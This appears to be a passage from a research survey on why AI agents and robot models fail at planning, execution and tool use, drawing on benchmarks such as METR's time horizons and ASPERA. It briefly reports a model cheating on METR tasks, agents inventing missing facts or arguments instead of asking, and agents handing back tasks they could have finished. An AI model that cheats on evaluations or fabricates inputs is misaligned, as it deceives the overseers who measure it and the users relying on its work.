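Recognising familiar puzzles can't account for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised problems. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the disguise, so it might have relied on memory there. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and also by seven in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

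A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, has also done well on the original kind of test. It averaged about 97% without planning tools on four sets of problems, including a disguised Blocksworld, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, although a separate check on their plans is still useful. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems with normal names. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles, it solved 16 problems and LAMA solved 34. Conventional planners also need far less computing power, and some can guarantee the shortest plan.

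Language models can also waste steps when goals interfere with each other. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles with either one or two needed blocks in each tower. The model solved about 58% of each kind, but found the shortest plan for 21% of the one-block puzzles and 10% of the two-block puzzles. Its valid plans for the two-block puzzles were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans for the simpler, one-block puzzles as almost always optimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%.

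### Impossible tasks

An agent needs only one working plan to show that a task is possible, but it has to rule out every plan to show that a task is impossible. *Agent Planning Benchmark* tests the second case with 400 tasks that the researchers each made impossible in one of four ways. The table shows how often each model correctly refused.

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
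|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints contradict each other | 78% | 80% | 77% | 65% | 72% |
| Information is missing | 39% | 40% | 65% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool is missing | 30% | 75% | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Visual evidence is unavailable | 64% | 89% | 11% | 16% | 53% |

Models don't automatically get better at recognising impossible tasks as they get better at planning. GPT-5 noticed missing tools and images much more often than GPT-4o did, but it was no better at noticing missing information. Models often made up the missing fact and carried on. Gemini 3 Pro refused impossible tasks less often than its predecessor in three of the four groups, even though it wrote many more correct plans for possible tasks.

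A model that refused every task would also do well on these figures. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) avoided this problem by mixing 10 impossible tasks with 40 possible ones. Across all models and methods, the agents recognised the impossible tasks in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly called a possible task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they could have been much more cautious without refusing too often. The researchers deliberately chose older models without built-in thinking, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so the 8.9% is weak evidence about current models.

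Newer models still make this mistake at least occasionally. In one *COCOABENCH* task, an agent had to schedule four sessions to suit every participant, or report that this was impossible. It was impossible because the participants' requirements conflicted, but GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, submitted a schedule that broke at least one person's requirements.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They gave 11 open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one general ability did. The first is judging whether an action is allowed and what it will change. The second is judging what can ever be reached, and what every successful plan has to pass through. The probability of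 a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question on each, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, being strong in one ability can't make up for being weak in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly 18% of the time, and raising the first to 0.99 brings this only to 20%.

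Larger size and more thinking improved the first ability but left the second almost unchanged. Proving that a task is impossible depends heavily on the second, because the agent has to know that no sequence of steps reaches the goal. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest models. If the same pattern holds for those models, they will keep attempting some impossible tasks even as their ordinary plans improve. This weakness would not explain the failures on tasks with missing information, where the agent only has to notice that something is missing.

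### Early choices in long projects

In a long project, a bad decision may not cause trouble until much later. Suppose an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, in which all numbers have the same type, and builds the whole program around that fact. Lua 5.3 has a separate type for whole numbers, so upgrading the interpreter to support it would mean reworking code throughout the program.

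*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 projects, such as taking a Lua interpreter from version 5.1 to 5.5. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, with a time limit of two to four hours per step, and the agent starts each new step from the code it has already written. It solves the project only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps and solving the whole project in 18.5% of its attempts. There were 38 projects that no model solved in any attempt.

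Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad early choices could produce this pattern, but so could projects that are hard from beginning to end, or the mixing of strong and weak models in the figures. Most steps also repeat tests of earlier features, so one uncorrected bug can make an agent fail several steps in a row even if the design is sound.

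The overall scores also don't show whether Opus succeeds because of good early design or because some projects are easier. If it passed each step with a probability of 56.8%, independently of the others, it would complete an eight-step project about 1% of the time. Its actual completion rate is 18.5%, so its successes cluster in certain attempts, but either cause would produce that clustering.

Many failures come too early for accumulated design problems to be the main cause. Across all the models, only 34.9% of attempts still had a perfect record in the first fifth of the project, and 9.0% did by the last fifth.

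Results by project type give some support to the idea that design matters. Agents solved 15.0% of projects that asked them to speed up an existing library, but only 2.9% of those that asked them to build a program and then upgrade it version by version. In the second type, the agent has to build each upgrade on its own earlier design. However, the size of the first step may also explain the lower rate. The reference solution for one of these projects, a PHP interpreter, has about 37,000 lines.

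A direct test would run each step twice, once from the agent's own code and once from a correct version of the earlier work. As *SlopCodeBench* (2026) points out, replacing the agent's code removes the link between its early decisions and its later problems. The difference in success would therefore measure the combined effect of the inherited code's design and bugs. Zeng and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

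*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends giving both versions the same time and computing budget, and gives an example of how a simple comparison can mislead. In one set of long software tasks, agents that compressed their record of the work partway through failed all 71 attempts, while the others succeeded 8.9% of the time. Compression may have removed important information, or it may have been more common in attempts that were already going badly.

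## Execution in software: carrying out a known plan

An agent with a good plan can still get any of its many small steps wrong. These errors are hard to isolate in ordinary runs, because a wrong figure in a report may come from a copying mistake or from a misunderstanding of the task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated them by supplying everything except the execution.

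The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "alone" is 46, "doubt" is −64 and "adult" is 84, and the model gets them one at a time in that order, the correct totals are 46, −18 and 66. The list of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires, so a wrong total is an execution error.

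*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models fail once a problem gets long enough, and many readers took this as a limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before failing. That argument alone is not decisive, since a model can begin a plan well without knowing how it ends. Their experiment removes this doubt by giving the model the plan.

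### From step accuracy to task length

Let p be the probability that a model gets one step right. Assume that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The probability of getting H steps right in a row is then pᴴ. To find the longest task that the model completes with a required success rate s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

pᴴ = s

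H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5) and a step accuracy of 99%, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, H is about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

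When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles that length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles it, and so does raising accuracy from 99.5% to 99.75%. On a test of single steps, those gains of half a point and then a quarter of a point would look like slowing progress, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

By this formula, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right still fails 63% of tasks with 1,000 steps. So if people give agents longer tasks as the agents get better, the fraction of runs that fail in execution may hardly change.

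### Errors that breed errors

The experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy. In the first tests by Sinha and colleagues, open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were given one word per turn and answered without thinking. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have had a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without an error. For the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, that chance fell below one half within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn.

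A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the scoring does not cause this drop. The models were almost perfect at looking up a value and at adding two numbers when they did each task on its own. They began to make mistakes when they had to maintain a total, and made more when they also had to look up values.

In both families, larger models stayed accurate for longer, although most of the models started with nearly the same accuracy. Size therefore helps with execution even when a task requires no extra knowledge. Taking a majority vote among many answers from one small model helped only marginally.

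Accuracy could decline because the history gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, and then measured accuracy at turn 100:

- **With a correct history**, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. This effect shrank with size and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters.
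- **With errors in the history**, accuracy fell further, and it fell more the more errors there were. This happened even in the largest models tested without thinking, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is no reason to expect that making a model larger will remove the effect.

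With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Their training rewarded correct results over likely continuations, which may explain this. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

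Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps but not trained to think still made more errors after a bad history. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the process.

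Deleting old turns from the history did help. It suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. An agent repairing a program can't discard its history as freely, because it may need a record of the fixes it has already tried.

### How many steps fit in one reply

An agent often has to complete many steps before it gets new input. Sinha and colleagues therefore also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six words. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled more than 100.

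The table shows the limits of four leading thinking models in 2025. The error rates in the last column come from the horizon formula with s = 0.8.

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but their step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points (99.99% and 99.81%). These limits on list length are approximate because the researchers could afford to test each frontier model on only 20 to 50 lists.

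A newer study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, suggests that execution is still weak without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). It covers 43 benchmarks on which models have to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and the question length at which frontier models reach that level has doubled roughly every year since 2019. These questions require more than execution, so the result supports the running-sum finding only indirectly.

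### Does a running sum resemble real work?

An agent with a command line could add the numbers without mistakes by running a short program. The experiment therefore matters most for steps that are hard to do with code, such as reading fifty hotel descriptions and keeping track of which ones meet a traveller's conditions.

A good score on adding long lists also need not show that a model can carry out a long sequence of steps, because in theory it could learn to add the whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore had models multiply a chain of small matrices, which probably can't be shortened in the same way. As with addition, models managed far more steps when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, none could multiply even two matrices.

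In real tasks, the agent can also often undo a mistake, which the scoring of the running sum does not credit. If it notices and repairs a fraction c of its errors, each step does lasting damage with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), so the length of task it can complete grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − c). An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine in ten of its errors would have even odds of completing 693 steps instead of 69.

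To look for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that Zhu and colleagues had annotated. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% of those in the WebShop online store and 48% of those in the ALFWorld household. This is much weaker evidence than the rewritten histories, because an agent will also make one mistake after another when a task is too hard for it. Some of the annotations they counted also describe inefficient plans, which are planning errors.

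Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that is closer to an experiment. The agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but under 10% when the same tasks came after a longer history, even though the context window still contained the necessary information. Most of the agents that failed had lost track of the goal and were repeating themselves. The study does not show whether the length of the history or the errors in it caused the drop.

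### Tool calls that fail

A software agent acts mostly through tool calls, in which it names a function and supplies arguments such as a date and a destination. If a call is malformed, with a misspelled function name or a missing bracket, the software usually returns an error message and the agent can try again. But the software usually carries out a well-formed call that is wrong, such as a search for the wrong Friday, without reporting an error.

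ToolScan, a benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues review, lists seven kinds of tool error. Errors such as invented function names and invalid formatting usually trigger an error message, but others, such as a wrong argument value or too few calls, often don't. In another study that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, models given an incomplete request tended to make up the missing argument instead of asking for it.

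Models are fairly good at choosing a single function call and filling in its arguments, but they do much worse when they must track information across several turns. Strict formats do not necessarily help. On tests that require several calls, models using a dedicated function-calling mode got the number of calls wrong in 77.5 cases on average, compared with 21 for models given ordinary written instructions.

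*ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) shows how the mix of errors changes with capability. Its agents act as office assistants and answer requests such as "schedule lunch with my entire team tomorrow at noon" by writing a short program. The prompt includes full documentation for the 69 functions and data types they can use, which cover calendars, rooms and staff. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 10.8% of the 250 tasks, GPT-4o completed 45.3% and o1, an early thinking model, completed 80.1%.

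Malformed programs were rare even for weak models. Only 1.2% of GPT-3.5's programs and 6% of those by CodeGemma, a model with 7 billion parameters, had syntax errors. The other errors fell into three groups:

- **Execution errors.** The program crashes, for example because it asks for an employee's team under a name that doesn't exist in the library.
- **Task-completion errors.** The program runs but does the wrong thing. Asked to move some meetings to the next day, one agent created copies and left the originals in place.
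- **Handback errors.** The agent returns the task to the user when it could have finished it. One asked for a new date for a Christmas party because of a rule about weekends that did not apply.

Execution errors made up a larger share of failures for weaker models, and the other two kinds made up a larger share for stronger ones. These shares alone don't show that crashes became rarer, but counts from a closer analysis suggest they did. Out of 125 programs from each model, Coca and colleagues debugged crashes in 66 from GPT-3.5 and 33 from GPT-4o. If those programs are representative, the crash rate fell from 53% to 26%.

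Many of the programs that crashed also contained another error. After the researchers fixed the crash by hand, about half of GPT-4o's programs would have completed the task, but only a quarter of GPT-3.5's. The remaining errors are also harder to undo. A crash produces a message that the agent can react to, but a meeting scheduled with the wrong people may go unnoticed until they arrive.

More capable models handed control back to the user more often. Across all the tasks, GPT-3.5's programs contained 52 instructions to return to the user, GPT-4o's 170 and o1's 291. Some of these are correct, because some requests are ambiguous or impossible, but a more cautious agent can also hand back more tasks it could have completed.

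Choosing the functions was a bigger obstacle than calling them. With the complete documentation and one example program, o1 had a success rate of 72.8%. When it had the same example but had to pick out the relevant functions before writing its program, it found only 67% of them, and its success rate fell to 28.4%. By this report's definitions, much of that 44-point gap is a planning problem, although missing documentation can also make an agent call a function wrongly.

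ASPERA's models date from 2024, and its agents get only one attempt, so they cannot read an error message and try again. Its pattern also does not hold on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5 solved the most tasks of the models in the failure analysis but had by far the most tool-use failures, possibly because of the tight limit on turns.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Chen, Wang and Qu stress in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) that this differs from the number of steps in a task, which the running sum measures.

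As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. For some tasks they have to estimate the time instead. They then run each agent six times on every task and fit a curve that relates its success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

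Here h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, t / h is 1, so the probability of success is one half. The agent is usually several times faster than a person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 12 hours.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long and nearly all the others have become easy. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

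In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where a task requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

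The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

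Results on METR's tasks may also carry over poorly to everyday work, which is usually less well specified and harder to score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's figures for its internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the comparison shows how much the horizon depends on the type of work, but it does not prove that METR's measurements are wrong.

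The horizon gives an upper limit on the rate of unrepaired execution errors. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions on tasks that it completes half the time. By the horizon formula, unrepaired errors of all kinds then average about one in 720 actions, so those in execution can't be more common than that. If the agent later completes half of the tasks that require 1,000 actions, the limit halves. But METR's figures are in human time, and agents often take fewer actions than people because they write a piece of code in one go. Some of the growth in the horizon may therefore come from taking fewer actions, and some from better planning or repairing more mistakes.

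METR's tasks also differ in kind from the running sum. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By the same rule, GPT-5's 2,176 additions are not a long task, since several people could each add up part of the list. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried.

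METR's data for GPT-5 suggest that most failures on such tasks depend on the particular task rather than on accumulated random slips. The model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had an even chance of a fatal slip, six runs of the same task would all turn out alike only about 3% of the time. However, a tool call that the agent always gets wrong would also produce this pattern.

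## Execution in robots: moving and grasping

A robot can't always retry a failed action the way a software agent can rerun a sum, because closing the gripper too early may knock the cup off the table. Physical execution depends on contact and friction, which vary between objects and which a camera can't measure directly. The robot's hardware also adds errors. On cheap arms, the joints have some play, the motors are imprecise, and the camera's coordinates don't quite match the arm's. The robot also has limited time to act. In one laboratory set-up, it had 40 milliseconds per cycle to sense, compute and move.

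Robots have also had far less to learn from than language models, which train on text that people had already written. Someone usually has to steer a robot through a task to produce each example. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) cites an early project, RT-1, that needed 17 months and 13 robots to collect 130,000 demonstrations. That is about 20 per robot per day. Any remaining fumbles could be due to this shortage of practice just as easily as to a lasting difficulty with execution.

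### From random numbers to a movement

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model from the electronics company Xiaomi. Its vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network uses this output and the robot's current position to generate a "chunk", a short series of changes to the gripper's position, angle and opening width.

The second network makes the chunk out of random numbers, by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε:

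x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network receives x and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, v = a − ε. At work the robot has no demonstration to copy, so the software starts from noise and follows the network's predictions in five steps:

x ← x + 0.2v

Suppose the right movement is 10 mm forward and the random starting value is −2 mm. A perfect network predicts v = 12 at every step, so x goes from −2 to 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and 10. When there are several good movements, different random starting values can also lead to different ones. If half the demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would drive the gripper into the vase.

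Chunks make the motion smoother but delay corrections. At 50 movements per second, a robot that carries out a chunk of 50 before it looks again acts for a full second on an old picture.

The model never outputs an estimate of the object's position, so a recording of a missed grasp doesn't show whether the model misjudged the position or generated a bad movement.

### Failures on a low-cost arm

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four models on the SO-101, a cheap open-source tabletop arm. The four tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each model learned from 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 320 runs on the real arm. ACT, the simplest model, learns only from the demonstrations. The other three, including Physical Intelligence's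 π0.5, are vision-language-action models that had already been trained on other data.

Yu and Qiu conclude that execution is the main source of failure for every model, including π0.5, which had the fewest semantic failures. They measure semantic failures by "state mismatch", in which the robot continues as if an earlier step had worked, for example by transporting an object it never picked up. By the definitions used here, that is at least partly a failure of checking. They base their conclusion on error shares. Dividing their counts by all 80 runs per model gives the error rates.

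| Model | Success | Unstable grasp: share of failures | Unstable grasp: rate | State mismatch: share of failures | State mismatch: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.8% | 94% | 62.5% | 98% | 65.0% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 93% | 62.5% | 70% | 47.5% |
| Wall-X | 51.3% | 100% | 48.8% | 62% | 30.0% |
| π0.5 | 56.3% | 91% | 40.0% | 46% | 20.0% |

The rate of unstable grasps fell by more than a third, from 62.5% with ACT to 40% with π0.5. State mismatches fell faster, by more than two thirds. Unstable grasps make up almost the same share of failures for both models, which on its own could suggest that better models don't fix this error.

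The labels can't show which error came first. The paper's method assigns one primary cause to each failure, yet π0.5's 35 failures have 85 labels. The counts for unstable grasps and repetitive movement are nearly identical in every model, so the two labels probably often describe the same event, in which a robot misses an object and keeps trying.

Colour sorting accounts for 18 of π0.5's 35 failures, and all 18 are labelled as unstable grasps. The same model on the same arm moved the pen successfully 19 times out of 20. The blocks may be harder to grip than a pen, or the instruction may not have singled out one block clearly enough, so the robot reached uncertainly.

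### The same arm with the object named

Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026), in *Spa-Bench*, separated these two possibilities in an experiment, again on the SO-101. Their robots had to find an object from a description, such as the crushed can closest to a toy aeroplane. In matching runs with the same scene and movement, the instruction named the can instead. Naming the can comes close to supplying the correct output of one stage and seeing what still fails. The table shows the results for the 120 scenes that each model attempted both ways. The models had met each description and each object before, but not in these pairings.

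| Model | Success with a description | Success with the object named |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 41.7% | 81.7% |

Naming the object in the instruction eliminated between two thirds and three quarters of the failures. The models still failed in 11% to 18% of runs, which is a rough upper limit on how often they failed at the movement itself. Most of these remaining failures came from two of the six tasks. In the other four, the models succeeded in 92.5% to 95% of runs when told which object to move, similar to π0.5's result with the pen. The comparison is imperfect because the direct instructions had appeared in training and the described pairings had not.

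Tien-Smith and colleagues labeled each failed run with the one error most directly responsible, and these labels agree with the experiment. The three models failed 489 runs with unfamiliar pairings. In at least 297 of them (61%), the robot picked the wrong object or never moved. The models failed all 150 counting tasks, such as leaving exactly one object in the bowl, and in 148 of these the arm stayed still.

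Two studies of the same arm, both including π0.5, point to different bottlenecks. *Spa-Bench* deliberately uses easy movements and difficult descriptions, so it can't show how often robots fail at harder movements. But it shows that a failed pick-up is weak evidence of poor motor control unless the robot had identified the right target.

### Less than a centimetre

A robot that has chosen the right object can still narrowly miss it. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on a two-armed robot that cleaned a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzipped a bag and folded shorts. They labelled 180 failures, some from simulation, by the earliest error that led to each one. Grasp errors were the most common at 32%, followed by releasing an object at the wrong moment (18%) and gradual drift off course (15%). When objects had moved, two of the models brought the gripper to roughly the right place about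 80% of the time, but then often missed by less than a centimetre.

Zhang and colleagues trace the grasp errors mainly to drifting visual estimates and depth sensor noise, which place the object slightly to one side of its real position. In those cases, the arm may have moved exactly as intended. They count perception errors separately, at 9% of failures. Moving all the grasp errors into that class would raise it to 41% and leave no failures attributed to grasping. They acknowledge that many scenes are hard to attribute to a single cause.

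A grasp can also fail because of the plan. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the winner of a 2025 contest in simulated household chores, a model built on π0.5. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings, ten for each of 50 tasks, and sorted the errors into ten types. Failure to grasp occurred in more tasks than any other type. In most cases the object, such as a book lying flat on a table, had no edge the robot could grasp, and the robot needed to slide it to the table's edge first. Omitting that step is a planning error by the definitions used here. Wrong estimates of depth or location were also common.

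Other errors in these recordings were unrelated to movement. The robot picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet they belonged in, and in one run it put a shoe in the fridge. Rasouli and colleagues counted each type of error only once per task, so their ranking shows how many tasks each error appeared in, not how often it happened.

An older study shows how much the mix of errors depends on whether a task demands precise movement. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, early 2025) analysed 110 failures by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no special robot training. In the household tasks, GPT-4o chose commands such as "pick up" and the simulator carried them out. In the manipulation tasks, it had to write the gripper's position, angle and opening as seven numbers. Perception errors made up 4% of failures in the household tasks and 33% in the manipulation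 tasks. GPT-4o also failed more of the manipulation tasks, so the relative difference is even larger across all runs, at roughly 2% against 23%.

The largest class in both was "planning", with 55% and 44%. But in manipulation these were mostly inaccurate gripper positions, which would count as execution errors in other studies. Removing the coloured boxes that marked objects in the image lowered GPT-4o's success on basic manipulation from 39.6% to 27.1%, so some of its misplaced movements depended on what it could locate. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 18 later models, scores on perceiving a scene and on choosing where to touch an object strongly predicted success at manipulation.

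### Testing the shortage of data

If robots fail mainly for lack of practice, more data should reduce failures even when the hardware stays the same. Xiaomi tested this fairly directly. Collecting data by steering robots is slow, so the company had people carry out tasks with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. Researchers trained versions of a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of this data, gave each the same further training on robots, and tested them on four tidying and packing tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

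Without the handheld data, the model failed 74% of the time. On the same robots, it failed 47% of the time with about 2,500 hours of the data, 31% with 10,000 hours and 25% with 20,000 hours. At putting away shoes, which involves a lot of contact, its failure rate fell from 100% to 25%. Larger models also failed less often. With 20,000 hours of data, a model with 2.6 billion parameters failed 39% of the time and one with 10.5 billion failed 21%.

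Practice on varied tasks also reduces how much training a robot needs to learn a new one. After longer training, on more than 100,000 hours of data, Xiaomi's model learned four new tasks from an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations each. It then succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 40% for π0.5. When refilling a printer, it succeeded in 70% of runs, while the better of two earlier models succeeded in 20%.

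Other studies also found that robots perform better with more training data. In *UniWAM* (2026), average task completion in unfamiliar conditions rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady gains from 3,000 to 20,000 hours on three types of robot. Even a small amount of extra data can help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, never folded the shorts after 100 demonstrations but succeeded 52% of the time after 200, while the other three models still never succeeded.

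These success rates mix all the stages, so the gains may come as much from recognising objects as from handling them. *RoboInter* (2026) comes closer to isolating execution. It compared a complete system with one whose movement network received correct intermediate signals, such as where to grasp. The network with the correct signals benefited more from extra data, while the planning part improved more slowly. We would expect the opposite if execution errors were the ones that persist.

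The best evidence on the other side comes from *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), in which robots learned from first-person video of people. As the video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours, success in new scenes rose from 49.1% to 73.2%, or about nine points for each tenfold increase. In familiar scenes, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0%, so robots still failed 11% to 13% of the time with 500 times as much video. But another version of the model did improve in familiar scenes, from 71.2% to 80.0% at 10,000 hours. Video of human hands may also be better for teaching a robot what to do with an object than how to grip it.

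Counting hours also overstates how much a robot dataset can teach. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that robot recordings resemble each other so closely that much of a dataset acts like repeated data. New objects and surroundings often help more than further examples of the same situation, according to a review of the field in *Teach and Grow* (2026). Waymo's forecasting models had 447,000 hours of driving to learn from, more than 20 times as much as Xiaomi used in its scaling experiment.

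### The cost of precision

More practice removes failures much more slowly when a task leaves little room for error. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained over 100 models in simulation on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm. At each clearance, the failure rate F fell with the number of demonstrations N roughly as

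F = kNᵃ

where k is a constant and a is negative. At 10 mm a was −0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm it was −0.19, and halving them took nearly 40 times as many.

They also looked at how many demonstrations a fixed success rate requires as the clearance P shrinks, and found

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where m, n and c are constants fitted to the results. As P approaches c, the first term grows without limit, so no amount of data would be enough at that clearance. For the basic set-up c was 2.35 mm.

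If c came from the physics of the task, this would be a strong case for errors that persist. But it moved when Xu and colleagues changed the system:

| Peg-insertion set-up | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Without the camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| Basic set-up | 2.35 mm |
| Cleaner demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation between scenes | 1.00 mm |

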